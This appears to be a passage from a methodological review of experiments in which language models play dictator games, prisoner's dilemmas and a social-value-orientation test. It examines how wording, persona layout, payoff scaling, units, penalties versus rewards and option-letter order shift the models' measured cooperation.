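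Dong and colleagues wrote 40 payoff-equivalent descriptions of each of seven economic tasks. They fitted one rule to a model's choices under some of the descriptions and another to its choices under a new description, then compared the two rules' predictions for the new description. The average distance between the predictions was 0.525 for the dictator game and 0.052 for choices between lotteries, where 0 means the rules always agree and 1 means they never do. Descriptions therefore seem to matter much more when the task involves sharing.

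The distance doesn't measure direction, so it can't confirm that market settings make models selfish. It can also be large when the two rules' predictions differ only slightly. Across all seven tasks, using the borrowed rule increased the typical prediction error by about 1% when models reasoned step by step and 3% when they didn't. A wide range of ordinary descriptions may therefore shift a model's offers much less than the currency trade shifted OLMo 2's.

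## Moral wording and prompt layout in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves, so wording that makes a model defect slightly more often could end cooperation between two models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), gives the full prompts and a more detailed analysis.

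The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 points set out in the first section. GPT-5.2 was the main model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 served as checks. Every condition had 30 runs. The model played either a copy of itself with the same prompt or one of four fixed strategies:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- choose at random in each round
- tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the model's previous move

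The researchers changed three parts of the prompt, one at a time: the description of the game, the layout of the model's persona and the display of earlier rounds.

### A persona that aims for the highest payoff

Every condition used the same persona, "a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", with an instruction to study the opponent for "exploitable patterns". Cooperation rates under this persona therefore don't measure a model's default generosity. A model may cooperate often because that is good strategy in a repeated game, or rarely just because it is following the persona.

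Estimating a model's default behavior requires a neutral control. Phelps (2025) included one in an earlier experiment, in which GPT-3.5 played the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma in five roles. Four roles were cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish, with descriptions such as "ruthless equities trader", and the fifth was the control. Ye and colleagues have no neutral control, so their experiment measures how consistently a model follows one instruction when the surrounding text changes.

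### Fairness, exploitation and risk

The first manipulation changed the description of the two actions, with the persona always written as prose.

| Framing | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | "Cooperate" | "Defect" |
| Moralised | "Cooperate fairly with the other person" | "Exploit the other person for personal gain" |
| Risk | "Cooperate, which is safer but vulnerable" | "Defect, which is riskier but potentially higher reward" |

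All three versions state the same payoffs and tell the model to maximise its total. Ye and colleagues tabulate the differences in cooperation rates between framings, not the rates themselves. The table shows these differences in percentage points for two copies of a model playing each other. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

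| Model | Canonical to moralised | Canonical to risk | Moralised to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3* | +4.7 | −14.7* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3* | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2* | −6.7* | −8.8* |

In the first paper, GPT-5.2 clearly cooperated more under the moralised framing than in the canonical version. DeepSeek's cooperation rose by only about 2 points, Claude's increase was negligible, and Gemini's estimated change was a decrease. The researchers still call increased cooperation under the moralised framing their most consistent pattern.

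GPT-5.2 responded much like the human players in the dictator game who became more generous when the selfish option was called stealing. But a model may also treat moral language as an instruction. A prompt that calls one option fair and the other exploitation reveals which one its writer approves of, and a model trained to follow its user's wishes may choose that option. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a general version of this problem, in which prompts contain the researchers' hypothesis and the results are "scripted rather than emergent".

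But the rest of the prompt told GPT-5.2 to maximise its points and look for exploitable patterns, so choosing "exploit" would have matched the persona's vocabulary. If the moralised text did act as an instruction, it partly overrode an explicit one. An experimenter could separate obedience from moral concern by keeping the moralised labels and adding a sentence saying that the user has no preference between the options.

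The moralised version also differs from the canonical one in ways unrelated to morality. It leaves out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", which a model may associate with a large literature, and it calls the opponent a "person". The 19 points therefore can't all be attributed to the words "fairly" and "exploit".

The risk framing is a questionable description of the game. In a single round, cooperating earns 0 or 3 and defecting earns 1 or 5, so defecting has the better worst case. Cooperation is safer only in that it avoids retaliation in later rounds. A model that cooperated more under this framing might have been following a misleading hint.

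In the published figures, GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19.3 percentage points from the canonical to the moralised version, so the canonical rate can't have been above 80.7%. Yet in the experiment on persona layout, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices with the same prose persona, the same payoffs and the ordinary labels "Cooperate" and "Defect". Either the two experiments used different surrounding text, or the same prompt gave quite different results on two occasions.

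Different wording may explain the gap of at least 17 points, because the appendix to the follow-up contains two plain descriptions of the game. In the canonical framing, the goal is to maximise total points, while in the base prompt the model is asked for "a reasonable action" and told that the other player is a model with the same prompt. If this difference explains the gap, incidental wording mattered almost as much as the moral language.

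### The same persona as prose, bullets and a table

Changing the prompt's layout had much larger effects. The researchers wrote the persona in three formats, as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table with labelled rows, and had each model play a copy of itself given the same layout. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with bullets than with prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

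The follow-up gives nearly the same figures and adds the other comparisons. All values are changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2's rate fell from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with bullets. DeepSeek's rate changed by only 1 point between those two layouts, but it fell by nearly 8 points from prose to table, which was statistically significant.

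Whether these shifts violate description invariance depends on whether the three personas mean the same thing. They have four parts in common.

| Part | Prose | Bullets | Row label in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
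| Adjustment | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| Manner | "a strategic participant"; "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

The table uses the same phrases as the bulleted list and adds labels. The prose, list and table have nearly the same content but differ in emphasis. In the prose, the participant focuses on the payoff, and competitiveness comes at the end of a subordinate clause. The table labels the payoff as the goal and competitiveness as a style. In the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" is one of four commands with equal standing.

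This matters in a prisoner's dilemma because earning a high payoff and beating the opponent are different aims. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 30 points each, and neither gets ahead. A model that took the bullets as four equal commands might defect to avoid falling behind, even if that lowered its own total. This would explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated far more with the labelled table than with the bullets, but not why Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at the same low rate with both.

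Even if the bullets stress competition a little more, a 75-point change is a very large response to that difference. The change is also hard to defend as good strategy, since the persona's first aim is a high payoff and GPT-5.2's average payoff fell from nearly 3 points a round to about 1.5.

The payoffs also show how the two copies behaved together. If c is the cooperation rate and m is the share of rounds in which the copies chose differently, the payoff averaged over both players is

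1 + 2c + ½m.

The reported drops in cooperation and payoff imply that GPT-5.2's copies chose differently from each other in only about 5 to 9% of rounds with the bulleted persona. Two players who each independently cooperated 23% of the time would differ in about 35% of rounds. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between prose and bullets is also wide, from 62 to 88 points, so runs varied a lot. Both facts suggest that most pairs settled into defection and a minority into cooperation.

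GPT-5.2's near-total cooperation with the prose persona isn't purely payoff-maximising either. The prompt gave the number of rounds, and defecting always earns more in the last round because no one can retaliate. Only 1.8% of all choices were defections, so at least 82% of last-round choices must have been cooperative. GPT-5.2 may have cared about something besides its payoff, ignored the approaching end, or reasoned that a copy with the same prompt would choose as it did. The cooperation rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

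Each layout had only one text, so the experiment can't fully separate layout from wording. A stricter test would present the same four sentences, in the same order, once as a paragraph and once as a list, then repeat this with several other personas.

Ye and colleagues use these results to judge a hypothetical claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably. They distinguish changes that matter to the social process under study from changes that should be irrelevant to it. They treat the description of the game as relevant because framing affects people too, so a researcher should state which framing a result applies to. They treat persona layout as irrelevant, so they call the claim "implementation-sensitive", meaning that it depends on incidental details of the experiment's setup. This verdict holds only if the layouts are equivalent. If the bulleted persona is a stronger instruction to compete,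 part of the effect comes from the different instruction.

### The display of earlier rounds

For the third manipulation, the researchers printed the history of earlier rounds as a table or as sentences such as "In round 1, you chose...". They also added or left out summary statistics, such as each player's cooperation rate and total payoff. The model could calculate these statistics from the history, so all four versions carry the same information.

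Cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 was lower with sentences than with a table, by 6.2 points without statistics and 3.0 points with them. The largest difference between any two displays was 2.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 for DeepSeek and 13.8 for Gemini, but Gemini's results varied too much between runs for its difference to be statistically significant. The evidence that the effect is small is therefore weak for Gemini but good for the other three models.

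This may be partly because many histories contained little to respond to. If two copies cooperate in every round, all four displays show the same record of constant cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5's results fit this explanation. Against the fixed strategies, which produce more varied histories, adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation by an average of 11 points, compared with 2 points against a copy. GPT-5.2 showed no such contrast, with changes of about 4 and 2 points.

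### Does play between two models enlarge the effect?

An example with invented numbers shows how interaction could turn a small effect into a large one. Suppose a model cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A new prompt gives it a 10% chance of defecting in any round even if its opponent has always cooperated. Against an opponent who always cooperates, its cooperation rate falls from 100% to 90%. If both players are copies of this model, the chance that neither defects is only 81% per round, and after one defection both soon defect for the rest of the game. Their average cooperation rate over ten rounds falls to about 45%.

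To measure such effects, Ye and colleagues compare a model's sensitivity in the two settings. For any two versions of a prompt, let Δ be the change in the model's cooperation rate. Then

A = S(copy) − S(fixed),

where S(copy) is the size of Δ when the model plays a copy, ignoring its sign, and S(fixed) is the average size of Δ across the four fixed strategies. Ignoring the sign stops a rise against one strategy from cancelling a fall against another. A positive A means that play between copies amplifies the effect, and a negative A means that it weakens it. The table gives the results for persona layout, in percentage points.

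| Model | Comparison | S(fixed) | S(copy) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Prose and bullets | 27 | 75 | +48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose and bullets | 32 | 78 | +46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose and bullets | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose and bullets | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose and table | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose and table | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose and table | 7 | 36 | +29 |
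| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose and table | 6 | 8 | +2 (not clearly different from 0) |

The researchers' main finding is that interaction amplifies the effect of persona layout for three models and weakens it for the fourth. This holds for prose versus bullets, but for prose versus a table, interaction sharply weakened the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their appendix compares 12 pairs of prompts for each of the four models, 48 comparisons in all. Based on their confidence intervals, interaction amplified the effect in 9 comparisons, weakened it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. They didn't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so a few of the 24 changes they detected may be due to chance. Amplification was not typical, and the largest examples all involve persona layout.

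Comparing the two settings also can't isolate the effect of interaction, because their prompts differ. The prompt for play against a fixed strategy describes an opponent that follows "a fixed external policy, unknown to you", while the prompt for play against a copy describes "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A payoff-maximiser has reason to treat these opponents differently, since a fixed policy might never punish defection, while a copy will probably respond much as the model itself would.

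GPT-5.2's results against a strategy that always cooperates suggest that the prompt's layout strongly affected its choices. Against that strategy, a player earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so its average score shows how often it cooperated. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with prose, and 1.46 more than with bullets. Since 2 points is the largest possible gap, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in practically every round with prose, about 73% of rounds with bullets and practically none with the table. But when it played a copy of itself, it cooperated in 97% of its choices with the table.

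Much of that reversal appeared in the first round, before either player could react to the other. With the table, GPT-5.2 must have defected in the first round against the fixed strategy. Against a copy of itself, it must have cooperated in at least 70% of its first-round choices, because only 3% of its choices in the whole game were defections. If both papers used the prompts printed in the follow-up, the description of the opponent is the most likely cause. Giving the model the same description in both settings would show how much of the amplification comes from the interaction.

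## Amounts, units and the way payoffs are shown

The experimenter chooses the numbers in an economic game. The sum can be $10 or $1,000, and the payoffs can be 3 and 5 points or 0.3 and 0.5. Some of these choices change what the player stands to gain, while others change only how the prompt expresses it. Only changes in expression can test description invariance, and experiments on language models often mix the two kinds.

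### Ten dollars, ten bitcoin and ten litres of water

Einwiller and colleagues built their dictator games from templates with blanks for the amount and the unit. They tried eight amounts, eight units and eight system prompts, changing one of the three at a time and leaving the other two at their defaults. The defaults were $10 and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The amounts included small and large whole numbers and numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

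The eight models tested have all since been replaced by newer versions. They usually split the sum evenly, whatever the amount, unit or system prompt. When they didn't, they mostly gave more than half. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the sum, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept the larger share more often than the others did. People in dictator games give about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel.

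DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split as the amounts and units changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied much more. It gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. It was also far more generous when the unit was written "BTC" than when it was written "Bitcoin".

The comparison between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" is the clearest of these tests of description invariance, because ten BTC and ten Bitcoin are the same thing. Gemini's response to the abbreviation therefore shows that it was inconsistent. Its response to larger sums doesn't show this, because a different amount or unit makes a different task, as the first section noted.

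One weakness is that each model interpreted its own answers. If a model confused the amount kept with the amount given, a gift of 30% would be recorded as 70%, but an even split would still be recorded correctly. The finding that models usually split evenly is therefore more reliable than the finding that some gave most of the money away. Having a second model interpret the same answers would have shown whether this confusion occurred.

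### System prompts from commercial chatbots

Four of the eight system prompts were empty or very short. The other four were long prompts from a public collection, written for the commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short prompts made little difference to most models, with Mixtral as the main exception. The DeepSeek prompt made several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, much more generous. The Grok prompt had a similar effect on those two. The Claude prompt changed little.

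The paper gives conflicting accounts of two other models. It lists DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 among those that became more generous under the DeepSeek prompt, but later describes DeepSeek as almost unchanged in all settings and Llama as not significantly affected by system prompts. The effects appear only in plots, so their exact size is unclear.

A long system prompt changes the experiment's design, so a model that gives more under one doesn't violate description invariance. The result still matters because researchers often test models with a one-line system prompt, while the public uses them with a long one, so the generosity measured in experiments may not carry over to the product. Nobody has shown which parts of the DeepSeek and Grok prompts caused the shift, but removing one paragraph at a time would be a simple way to find out.

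### Why multiplying the payoffs should change nothing

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by a positive number λ, the two values become

λ × 3p and λ × (5p + 1 − p).

Both payoffs have grown by the same factor, λ, so the larger one is still larger. The same is true for a player who also values the other player's points, because those grow by λ too. Game theorists therefore treat the two tables as the same game in different units.

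This reasoning fails if the player also cares about something that doesn't grow with the payoffs. In Krupka and Weber's model, for example, a dictator weighs money against how appropriate an action is. The invented numbers used earlier for their taking game show what happens when the sum rises from $10 to $100.

| Action | Utility with $10 | Utility with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 10 − 2.7 = 7.3 | 100 − 2.7 = 97.3 |
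| Take half | 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 | 50 + 2.7 = 52.7 |

A person with the same preferences might share $10 but keep $100, so with real money, a change in behaviour at higher stakes isn't a sign of inconsistency. But points may have no value outside the game. If the prompt doesn't say what a point is worth, 1,000 points in one version needn't be worth more than 1 point in another, and multiplying every payoff in the table by the same number changes little more than the description.

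### Fractions of a point

Two experiments have tested whether scaling the payoffs changes models' choices, using FAIRGAME, a software framework for running games between language models. Both used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the numbers are penalties, so lower is better. In the first, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. It reports more defection at 0.1 overall and little difference between 1 and 10. But GPT-4o defected more as the penalties got smaller, Mistral Large defected more as they got larger, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

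The second experiment is much larger and uses newer models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, with instructions for each player to minimise its total penalty. At scale 1, the penalties are 0, 2, 6 and 10. Each model played copies of itself in five languages, and each copy's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Every rate in the table comes from 200 games. The last column covers all ten scales, including the four not shown.

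| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.1% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 41.1% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 64.4% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 points |
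| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 63.6 points |

Even if a model ignored the scale, its ten measured rates would differ somewhat by chance. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games many times, and found that shuffling rarely produced a gap between the highest and lowest rates as large as the real one for any of the five models. They also repeated four of the scales for Gemini, and the rates changed by less than 4 points.

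Averaging cooperation rates across models hides much of the effect, because the rates often moved in opposite directions. The average varied by only 15.4 points across the ten scales, while the typical model's rate varied by 24.9.

Higher stakes don't easily explain Grok's choices. In English, it cooperated in every round when the penalties were multiplied by 10, in 72% of rounds when they were multiplied by 100, and in every round again when they were multiplied by 1,000. A player who cared about the size of the penalties might cooperate more or less as they grew, but would have little reason to cooperate less and then more again.

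The numbers are a more likely cause, and most of the large changes involved fractions. Fractional payoffs are rarer in text than whole numbers, and models split them into tokens differently. The number of decimal places had little effect on Gemini. Writing the payoffs with three decimals instead of two changed its cooperation by about 1 point, but moving from scale 0.1 to scale 1 with three decimals changed it by 9.6 points. Han and colleagues also suggest that the interrogation story and the personas may play a part, because they stay the same while the penalties shrink or grow. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

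### Multiplying by 3 and by 10

Scaling the payoffs made no qualitative difference in another experiment. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar, from 0 to 100%, the other player's decision-making was to their own. A player earned 3 points for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

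Many of the models reasoned about similarity roughly as follows. Suppose the other player copies my choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 50%. (Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.) Multiplying every payoff by 10 changes the comparison to 20s against 10, but the threshold is still 50%.

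Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 3 and by 10 for five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B), and the pattern of choices stayed the same. They also tried a change that should matter, adding 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 5 points, so the similarity threshold for cooperation falls to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower levels of similarity. These three models therefore responded when the incentives changed but not when only the units did, as a consistent player should. GPT-5.4 mini's results don't help here because it defected whatever the similarity or the payoffs.

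The two scaling experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kundu and colleagues only made the numbers larger, while the biggest shifts in Han and colleagues' FAIRGAME experiment came from making them smaller. When Han and colleagues raised the scale from 1 to 10, no model's cooperation rate changed by more than 7 points. Kundu and colleagues couldn't have detected a change that small because they collected only ten answers per condition.

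Step-by-step reasoning may also explain part of the difference. Kundu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, and some worked out the 50% threshold. In the FAIRGAME experiment, the models used only about two tokens of output per decision on average (a token is a word or part of a word), so they couldn't have written out a calculation. The scale cancels out in the algebra, but a model that answers immediately may react to how the numbers look. Running the fractional scales with and without step-by-step reasoning would test this.

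### Payoffs given only as rankings

Kundu and colleagues also removed the numbers and told the models only how each player ranked the outcomes. A ranking contains less information than a payoff table, so this description isn't quite payoff-equivalent. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same ranking, whether mutual cooperation is worth almost as much as a lone defection or barely more than mutual defection. The similarity threshold depends on where mutual cooperation falls in that range, so a player who knows only the ranking can't calculate it.

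The models nevertheless behaved much as they had with numbers. Cooperation still rose with similarity, though the rates were much lower in the middle range, where models were switching from defection to cooperation. In their written reasoning, the models filled in payoffs of their own, usually the standard 3, 2, 1 and 0 or a scaled or shifted version, and then did the same calculation as before, which may explain why the pattern survived. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that models can do without numbers. If the original table had used less typical payoffs, the two conditions might have produced quite different choices.

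### Larger stakes and the order in which they appear

Yen have value outside the game, so multiplying an amount in yen raises the stakes for a human player. Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) had 162 Japanese students play 30 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen in random order. In each game, a player could keep the money or give it to the other player, who would receive double. With a stake of X, each player gets 2X if both give and X if both keep. If only one gives, the keeper gets 3X and the giver gets nothing. The students cooperated less as the stakes rose. This effect depended on the same people seeing several stakes, since comparisons between people who faced different stakes showed no effect.

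Other human evidence is mixed. Research on the British television show *Golden Balls*, which has a similar game, found less cooperation when more money was at stake, but List found no important effect in the American show *Friend or Foe?*

In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) repeated the yen experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained three games, one per stake, and the researchers varied their order across 400 prompts per model. None of the models reproduced the human pattern, a problem that could also affect newer models. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected at every stake.

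A game's position in the prompt mattered more than its stake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whatever the stakes. With only the order 100, 200, 400, cooperation would have fallen as the stakes rose, and the models would have seemed to behave like the students. In the reverse order, larger stakes would have seemed to increase cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 made similar choices whether the stakes rose or fell steadily, but its choices differed slightly in orders where the stakes did both.

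Polachek and colleagues also compared two descriptions of the game. The first asked whether to keep the money or give it to the other player, and the second presented the same choice as strategies A and B. The more abstract second version slightly lowered cooperation in GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 without changing how they responded to the stakes. GPT-3.5's answers were less consistent between the two.

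The models had no real yen to lose, so the experiment can show only whether they imitate people's response to stakes, and these models didn't. Dictator games don't suggest a general stake effect in models either. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share of larger sums, but the size of the pot barely affected the open-weight models in the Federal Reserve study.

### Penalties that look like rewards

Experimenters can also describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. The penalty table in the FAIRGAME experiments shows how easy it is to get this wrong. These are the numbers for one player at scale 1.

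| | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 6 | 0 |
| You choose B | 10 | 2 |

The table is a prisoner's dilemma whether its numbers are penalties or rewards, but the cooperative option changes. If the numbers are penalties, each player does better by choosing A whatever the other does, but both do better if they both choose B than if they both choose A. A is therefore defection and B is cooperation. If the numbers are rewards, these preferences reverse, so A is cooperation and B is defection. A selfish model that mistook the penalties for rewards would choose B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating.

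Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when it played in Vietnamese with the penalties multiplied by 0.1. Their paper also calls the numbers payoffs in one place and penalties in another. In the later experiment, the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this wording to match the published prompts. The wording is the same at every penalty scale, so it can't by itself explain why cooperation within a language changed with the scale.

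Mistaking penalties for rewards might explain why some models in that experiment cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3 cooperated in 79.8% of its choices when told "You are selfish" and in only 7.2% when told "You are cooperative". Grok also cooperated more as a selfish player at every scale, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. A model that took the numbers for rewards would choose B, the cooperative option, when selfish and A when cooperative. For Qwen3 and Grok, Han and colleagues suggest instead that a "cooperative" suspect may cooperate with the police rather than with the other suspect.

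On either explanation, the recorded cooperation rate is a poor measure of concern for the other player, because the scale of the numbers may have changed how models understood the game. Subtracting each penalty from 10 would help separate the explanations. The table would then show rewards of 4, 10, 0 and 8, with the same incentives and with B still the cooperative option. If "selfish" models no longer cooperated more often than "cooperative" ones, misread penalties would be the likely cause of the original result. If they still did, the interrogation story would be the more likely cause.

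## Option order and action letters

Most prompts for a two-option game label the options with letters and list one before the other. In the penalty table above, for example, A is defection and B is cooperation. Neither the letters nor the order affects the payoffs, so a consistent player should ignore both. But a model may prefer a particular letter or position, which can make its choices look cooperative or selfish for reasons unrelated to the other player.

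### How a letter can pass for cooperation

Suppose a model picks A on 70% of its runs, whatever A stands for. The experimenter will record a cooperation rate of 70% if A always means cooperation, but 30% if it always means defection. Counterbalancing corrects for this by varying the labels and the option order evenly across trials, so that a bias towards one label or position cancels out. In this example the average is 50%, which is the right figure for a model whose choices don't depend on what the options do.

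A preference for whichever option comes first causes the same problem, and is easy to confuse with a preference for the letter A because A usually comes first. The table shows the cooperation rate an experimenter would record for each kind of model.

| The cooperative option | Model that picks A 70% of the time | Model that picks the first option 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A, in first place | 70% | 70% |
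| A, in second place | 70% | 30% |
| B, in first place | 30% | 70% |
| B, in second place | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

An experimenter who always lists A first and only swaps the meanings of the letters will get 50% for both models and won't learn which bias each one has. To find out, the experimenter also needs some trials that list B first.

Counterbalancing also doesn't recover a model's real tendency to cooperate. Say a model picks A automatically on a share b of its runs, and otherwise cooperates with probability c. Its cooperation rate is then

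(1 − b)c + b if A means cooperation, and (1 − b)c if B does.

The average of the two rates is (1 − b)c + b/2. With b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the rates are 52% and 12%, and their average is 32%. The bias no longer favours cooperation or defection, but it still moves the result from 20% towards 50%. If the researcher publishes both rates, readers can subtract one from the other to get b and then calculate c.

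Letter bias distorts measured framing effects less than it distorts measured cooperation rates. If the labels stay the same and b is equal under both frames, the bias only makes the framing effect look smaller. A frame that changes b is a bigger problem. A confusing story, for example, might make a model choose by letter more often, and the experimenter would mistake this for a change in cooperation. Robinson and Burden reduced this risk by swapping the labels in half of their trials.

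### A preference for the letter A

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) report in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that Llama 3.1 70B prefers one action letter over the other. They had it play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose between A and B with fixed probabilities. They drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10, so neither letter had an advantage on average across many games. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what it had inferred about the opponent, then worked out which action would earn the most if that inference was right.

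Across 1,000 games, the model often gave the better action a probability above 90% when that action was A. When it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game.

Sobotka and colleagues then put B before A in the prompt. The extra probability stayed with A, so they concluded that the bias follows the letter rather than the position. They also ran games with the letters Z and Y, but only to test how well models inferred things such as the opponent's strategy, so these games don't show whether the bias would disappear or move to one of the new letters. The inferences were about as accurate with any of the labels, which suggests that the letter A affects how the model chooses rather than how well it understands the game. Writing the inferred strategy into the prompt weakened the bias.

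The bias differed in other models. GPT-5.4 mini, answering without step-by-step reasoning, leaned towards B, which was also the second option, so its bias could be towards the letter or the position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before answering and mostly lost the bias. A correction for one model therefore can't be applied to another, and the risk of bias is probably greatest in experiments that ask for only a single letter.

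These games measure whether a model picks the action that earns it the most, not whether it cooperates. A preference for the letter A would presumably carry over to a prisoner's dilemma with the same labels, but it might be stronger or weaker there. A letter can influence a choice more when the model otherwise has little preference between the two options.

### Reversing the options in a test of social values

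Order can also affect tests that psychologists designed to measure concern for others. One such test measures social value orientation, a scale from selfish to prosocial, using choices between ways to split points. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the standard test to eight models: four GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 models, two Qwen3.5 models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. All answered without reasoning first.

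The test has six items, each with nine possible splits. In the first item, the options run from 100 points for you and 50 for the other person to 50 for you and 100 for them. In the fifth, you get 85 points whatever you choose, and the other person gets between 15 and 85. The score is an angle,

SVO = arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50)),

where S is the average number of points you chose for yourself and O is the average you chose for the other person. A score below −12.04 degrees counts as competitive, one between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualist, one from there to 57.15 as prosocial, and anything higher as altruistic.

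Here is how two simple rules would score. Under the first, a player picks the option that gives them the most points and breaks ties by giving the other person as much as possible. Under the second, the player picks the most equal split.

| Item | Most for yourself (you, other) | Most equal split (you, other) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 75, 75 |
| 2 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
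| 4 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |
| Average | 92.5, 55.8 | 82.2, 74.7 |
| Score | 8 degrees (individualist) | 37 degrees (prosocial) |

Both scores are common among people. In the human data Saponara and colleagues used for comparison, 9% of participants scored 8 degrees and 14% scored 37.

The researchers reversed the order of the nine options in every item without changing the available splits. This lowered the models' scores on average. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano became less prosocial, while GPT-5.4 became more prosocial. The paper plots the average scores without listing them, so the directions of the changes are clearer than their sizes.

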